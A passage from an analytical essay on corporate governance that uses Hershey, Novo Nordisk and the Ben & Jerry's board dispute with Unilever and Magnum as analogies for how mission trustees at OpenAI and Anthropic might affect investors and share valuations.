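Later work suggests that the effect depends on how long a company has been listed. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that companies with two classes of shares started with higher valuations than similar companies with one, but lost that advantage within about a decade. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US securities regulator, reported in 2018 that, seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent extra votes traded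 at a discount to companies whose extra votes had an expiry date.

A plausible reason is that a founder's judgement is most valuable when the business is young and nobody else understands it. Years later the founder may be out of date but still in charge, and has often sold most of their shares. Jay Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks in their first three years. This is consistent with the explanation, since his finding covers only the early period.

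Because of the Class F share, control is further separated from ownership at Anthropic than at most dual-class companies. If the pattern in earlier listings holds, investors might pay full price at first and apply a discount later, as the founders' stake shrinks and their control stays the same. The lack of a visible discount in the first two weeks of trading is therefore poor evidence about whether investors will apply one in 2035.

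Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is even more extreme because it has no economic stake. A simple extrapolation from Gompers and his colleagues would predict a large discount, but their result depends partly on insiders using control to benefit themselves. Anthropic's trustees have few ways to do that, since they can't award themselves stock or put relatives in charge of a division. The risk for investors is that the trustees will be too cautious or inattentive, which the dual-class studies don't measure separately.

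### Are these cases a guide to AI laboratories?

Fried and Reiter argue that Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors. The trustees who control Hershey need the company's money to run a school. They would break their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit, and Hershey's directors must put stockholders first. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives also depend on money from the company. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who conclude that the foundation owns Novo Nordisk "primarily for profit". The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable project to fulfil its mission.

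The events of 2025 support the difference in purpose between the Novo Nordisk Foundation and an AI laboratory's trustees. When the foundation finally used its votes against the board, it demanded a faster commercial recovery. A trustee at an AI laboratory who disagreed with the board over safety would more likely want the company to slow down. The Hershey and Novo Nordisk cases provide no estimate of how often such a disagreement would happen, which is the $h$ in the discount formula.

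The purpose of a controlling trust or foundation distinguishes these companies more usefully than its financial stake does. If a decision by each company's directors lowered its value by $10 billion, the Hershey Trust would lose about $3.1 billion at its 2005 stake, the Novo Nordisk Foundation at least $2.5 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation about $2.6 billion at its 26% stake. Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing. By financial stake, then, OpenAI is similar to Novo Nordisk, and only Anthropic is very different.

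The Hershey episode also suggests that a charity's large stake doesn't make the people who run it behave like investors. The trustees turned down Wrigley's offer of $89 a share and the price fell to $65, leaving the trust roughly $1 billion worse off than if they had accepted. But the money belonged to the school, while the trustees personally faced furious neighbours and a hostile attorney general. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. Ten of the 17 trustees chose to end the dispute.

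OpenAI's directors could approve a release because the people around them want it, even if a delay would cost the Foundation little, or they could refuse one that would earn the Foundation billions. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake to weigh against pressure from founders, employees or the public, so they may be more open to persuasion by any of these groups.

Fried and Reiter also make the legal duties at Hershey sound simpler than they are. Since November 2002 Pennsylvania law has required the trustees to consider the local economy, and the courts had already stopped them from seeking the highest price for Hershey on the school's behalf. Hershey therefore has a second, unofficial mission, to keep jobs in one part of Pennsylvania. The share price fell over eight weeks in 2002 as investors learned how strong that mission was.

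The price evidence from Hershey therefore applies only partly to Anthropic. It supports the idea that investors will pay noticeably less for a company whose controlling body they can't replace, even if that body needs the company to make money. If unaccountable control makes a company's cash flow 8% lower every year than it could be, the shares are worth 8% less, even without a dramatic refusal to sell something. An AI laboratory would also carry the risk of a mission-driven sacrifice. Combined with the 4.5% discount from a 1% yearly chance of permanently losing half the business, the total discount would be about 12%.

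At Anthropic, most of the first kind of discount would come from the founders, whose votes already prevent a takeover. Unlike the Hershey trustees' plan, ending the Trust's powers would not put the company up for sale, because the Class F share would remain. If the end of those powers surprised investors, the resulting change in Anthropic's share price would include little or no takeover premium, so it would measure the cost of the Trust more cleanly than the Hershey episode measured the cost of the Hershey Trust.

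## Ben & Jerry's: an independent mission board under a listed parent

Unlike Hershey's trustees and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice-cream maker, did not need their company to make money. In 2021 they decided to end sales in part of a foreign market, against the wishes of the company's only shareholder, the consumer goods group Unilever. Because Unilever is listed, this is one of the few cases where investors could react when a mission board gave up sales.

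### The agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978, took it public in 1984 and kept control through extra votes. By 1999 the shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, Fried and Reiter report, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought the whole company in 2000. To close the deal, it agreed to divide control of its new subsidiary:

| Matter | Unilever | Independent directors |
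|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Two, including the chief executive's | Nine, which they fill themselves |
| Chief executive | Appoints, after consulting one or two directors | Give advice |
| Finance and operations | Primary responsibility | No authority |
| Social mission | Its chief executive works with the board | Primary responsibility, through their majority |
| Brand | Day-to-day use | Can block licences and other trademark uses that they reasonably consider inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity" |

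Only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them. Unilever had nothing like Anthropic's failsafe.

A licence to sell ice cream abroad is a commercial contract, which put it under Unilever's authority, but it is also a use of the trademark, which the board could block. Giving each side "primary responsibility" for its own area didn't settle who had the final say when a decision fell in both areas.

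The mission was also open to interpretation. The documents listed 11 priorities, mostly about sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. The objectives could change as long as they stayed consistent with the company's "historical social mission", which the articles of incorporation called both progressive and nonpartisan.

The board and Unilever kept their conflicts private for about twenty years, although the directors sometimes considered suing. Both sides had a commercial reason to do so, since a public fight would have hurt a brand that depends on its values. Much of what the board wanted also probably cost Unilever little. Ben & Jerry's released flavours to celebrate Barack Obama's presidency and support action on climate change, which may even have increased sales. The most expensive known disagreement came in 2008, when the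 chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected. An investor reviewing this record in 2020 could easily have concluded that the board would never cause a serious loss.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories Israel has occupied since 1967. Activists began pressing the board to end those sales around 2014. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to distribution in Israeli settlements. A licence change that October excluded the territories, but Zinger kept selling there. He apparently had little choice, since Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live.

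On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Unilever had objected. The announcement also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that promise against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. The board could decide about the licence, but the website's staff worked for the chief executive.

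Several American states had laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and their pension funds began to sell Unilever's securities. Gioino writes that seven states did so but names only six. Combining those six with the states Fried and Reiter name gives seven: Arizona, Colorado, Florida, Illinois, New Jersey, New York and Texas. Meanwhile the activist investor Nelson Peltz was buying Unilever shares through his fund, Trian. He met Alan Jope, Unilever's chief executive, in late 2021 and advised him to end the boycott.

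Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. This included the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, but not the English one. Peltz joined Unilever's board the following month.

The independent directors sued Unilever that July, after the transfer had closed, and settled in December. Unilever promised to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with its consent, and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably refused two of her choices. In November the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld payments and blocked statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

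By then Unilever had announced that it would separate its ice cream business. The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's, began trading in December 2025. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum, so Fried and Reiter slightly overstate the effect of the separation when they say it protects Unilever's investors from ever being harmed by the board again.

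### What became of the board

Magnum changed the rules for directors, which Unilever had never done. It imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The other directors who left had refused to accept Magnum's compliance requirements. HNGN's *Ben & Jerry's Board Reduced to Two Directors After Magnum's Misconduct Allegations* (2026) reports that only two of the eight directors remained on 1 January, the chief executive and another company appointee.

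Magnum also accused Mittal of serious misconduct, citing an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity funded by the company, where she was a trustee. The audit raised concerns about grants to organisations where trustees held senior positions. Mittal called the removals a "midnight purge" and said that Magnum was hiding the audit report. In September, Magnum made further allegations about her conduct as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She has sued both companies for defamation. *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 28 October a judge in California said the court was unlikely to dismiss her claims and might transfer the case to New York.

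On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He found that the 2000 agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still sue on their own behalf over the new eligibility rules and the missed payments.

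The 2000 agreement gave the directors strong rights but limited power to enforce them. Anthropic's Trust may have a similar weakness, since it relies on the company and its larger stockholders for enforcement.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Independent directors are again a majority on the five-member board, but their predecessors didn't choose them.

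The brand is still politically active. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a spokesperson lists recent stands on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees, and a campaign called "Fudge Fascism". Cohen says Magnum has silenced the brand when it matters most. Both could be right if Magnum allows activism that customers like and stops activism that leads to lawsuits.

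In October the founders were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give the brand's employees shares. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that Magnum would have to agree, and that Magnum says the brand is not for sale.

### How much the boycott cost Unilever's shareholders

Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week after the announcement and more than a fifth over six months, and that the company lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value. Gioino gives no source for these figures and doesn't adjust them for the market's movement. They are also not quite consistent with each other. Fried and Reiter put Unilever's value before the fall at about $150 billion, so a fifth would be $30 billion, while $20 billion to $26 billion is only 13% to 17%.

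Ben & Jerry's made its announcement on a Monday. On the Thursday, Unilever published its half-year results and warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its profit margin. The shares fell by as much as 6% that day, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for this fall blames commodity prices in its headline. If the results account for 6% of the fall, only about 2%, or $3 billion, is left for the other four days. (The remainder would be somewhat larger if the shares recovered a little before Thursday's close.)

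Even that 2% may not have been caused by the boycott. If Unilever's shares typically move 1% a day for reasons unrelated to the market (an invented figure), they would typically move about 2% over four days by chance. The first week is therefore consistent with either no effect from the boycott or a loss of several billion dollars.

The six-month figure is worse evidence, because far more happened in the six months after the boycott announcement. Higher costs for ingredients, packaging and transport hurt makers of consumer goods throughout the period. Then, in January 2022, investors learned that Unilever had offered £50 billion for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Many thought the price far too high, and Unilever's shares fell about 7% on the first trading day after the news, two days before the six months ended. Unilever was then worth roughly $130 billion, so it lost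 about $9 billion in value that day, more than a third of the loss that Gioino reports.

The state divestments can't explain much either. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever shares, and Gioino puts the total for all the states at almost $1 billion, less than 0.7% of the company. When a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them, and Unilever's revenue stays the same. The price would stay down only if investors expected lower profits, for example because shoppers avoided Unilever's other brands.

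Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth. They present the loss as a measure of the damage, but its size is also a reason to doubt that the board caused most of it. Their paper mentions the disappointing results, while their online summary lists the lost billions and chief executive Jope's resignation among the consequences of the boycott. Jope announced his retirement in September 2022, and the Reuters headline on his departure mentioned the GSK "debacle" and Peltz's arrival.

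The share price evidence is therefore consistent with a cost of a few billion dollars at most in the first week, and is not good evidence for a cost of $20 billion. Unilever also had other burdens, including years of litigation and a great deal of management time, but these are small for a company of its size.

Magnum should be easier to study, because Ben & Jerry's is a much larger part of its business. Before listing, Magnum warned investors that the brand's governance could put its reputation and operations at risk. So far the dispute has not visibly hurt Magnum's sales. RetailDetail's *L'été prolongé fait sonner la caisse chez Magnum* reports that third-quarter revenue rose 12.1% to €2.51 billion, and that growth excluding currency effects and acquisitions was 9.6%, about twice what analysts expected. However, a long hot summer helped, and the figures cover all of Magnum's brands.

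### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter think the worst part is that the directors failed by their own standards. The directors wanted to end sales in the occupied territories, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell there. Fried and Reiter use "double trouble" for cases where mission guardians both harm investors and achieve the opposite of their mission, and "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the chance of this happening.

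Fried and Reiter trace the problem to three beliefs behind such structures: that a company should benefit society as well as its investors, that directors appointed by investors can't be trusted to do this, and that guardians can represent society instead. They object mainly to the third. Society never chose the guardians and can't dismiss them, so Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". An ordinary director who misjudges a fight may lose the job or some money, but a guardian with neither at stake can take a stand without working out whether it will succeed. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about winning.

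Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman and most of them then lost their seats. They therefore predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Fried also told Gioino that guardians are a burden even when there is no conflict, because managers in a fast-moving business must get one more group to agree.

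Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, or that society would be better off without them at OpenAI. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) gives the supporters' view that ordinary corporate governance is badly equipped for the risks of advanced AI. Guardians may be worth having even if they sometimes do too much, provided the harm they prevent is large enough.

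### Why guardians might give in to money

Most critics have the opposite worry, that these structures are too weak to resist commercial pressure. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita wrote after the OpenAI crisis that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much investment. Gad Weiss points out that venture capitalists who pay in stages can use the next payment as leverage, and that business partners and valuable founders have leverage too. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic", since these directors usually have neither shareholders nor money behind them.

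The history of Ben & Jerry's supports these critics at least as well as it supports Fried and Reiter. Unilever controlled the chief executive and the money, and it got its way on the licence within a year. It later cut off the foundation's funding, and the next owner replaced the board. The directors did too much in 2021, but they lost because they lacked the power to make their decision last.

The two theories may also describe different stages of the same process. Guardians who have never tested their power may overestimate it and provoke a fight. Their successors, who saw how the fight ended, may avoid refusing anything important. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's current directors have both examples to learn from, so they are more likely to be too cautious about confronting management than to stage another sudden revolt.

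### How well the example fits an AI company

Fried and Reiter have only three companies to study: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies have had guardians for a combined total of about 36 years, with two serious breakdowns. That is a chance of about 5.6% a year, but with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. Neither breakdown began with guardians holding back a dangerous product, and no guardian has publicly done that against management's wishes. This record is consistent with a yearly chance of a guardian doing so anywhere between zero and about 8%.

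The choice of companies also affects the result. Fried and Reiter include only companies whose missions were "sharply at odds" with investors' interests from the start, which excludes Hershey and Novo Nordisk. Ben & Jerry's may not have belonged in that group in 2000, because its listed priorities were mostly uncontroversial and Unilever tolerated them for two decades.

Fried discloses that he worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers. He doesn't say which dispute or which side hired him. This is a reason to check the paper's more contested judgments, though it doesn't refute the argument. For example, the paper calls Mittal "the anti-Israel Board chair" and argues that the boycott broke the requirement to be nonpartisan. Yet the board had celebrated a Democratic president with a flavour in 2009, and apparently nobody enforced the requirement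 then.

The directors' decision arguably failed to advance their mission rather than setting it back. If they had done nothing, Zinger would presumably have renewed his licence and kept selling. Their decision left sales much as they would have been, but it gave him firmer rights and took away the board's chance to stop him later. However, Ben & Jerry's itself no longer licenses the business, and the settlement directed some money to Palestinian farmers.

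A licence dispute is a weak analogy for a decision about a dangerous AI model. The directors gave up very little revenue directly, and the expected harm to Unilever came mainly from people angry about a political position. If the hypothetical laboratory's board delayed a model for six months, the loss would come from missed sales, and few customers would boycott a company for extra testing. Test results can also persuade people, which a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict rarely does.

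Unilever also had 17 months between the announcement and the end of the licence, and it owned what Zinger needed to continue. Investors in an AI laboratory could not get around a six-month delay in the same way, because the laboratory controls the model and the delay might end before they found a buyer or won in court. They would need help from the laboratory's managers and staff, which OpenAI's investors had in 2023.
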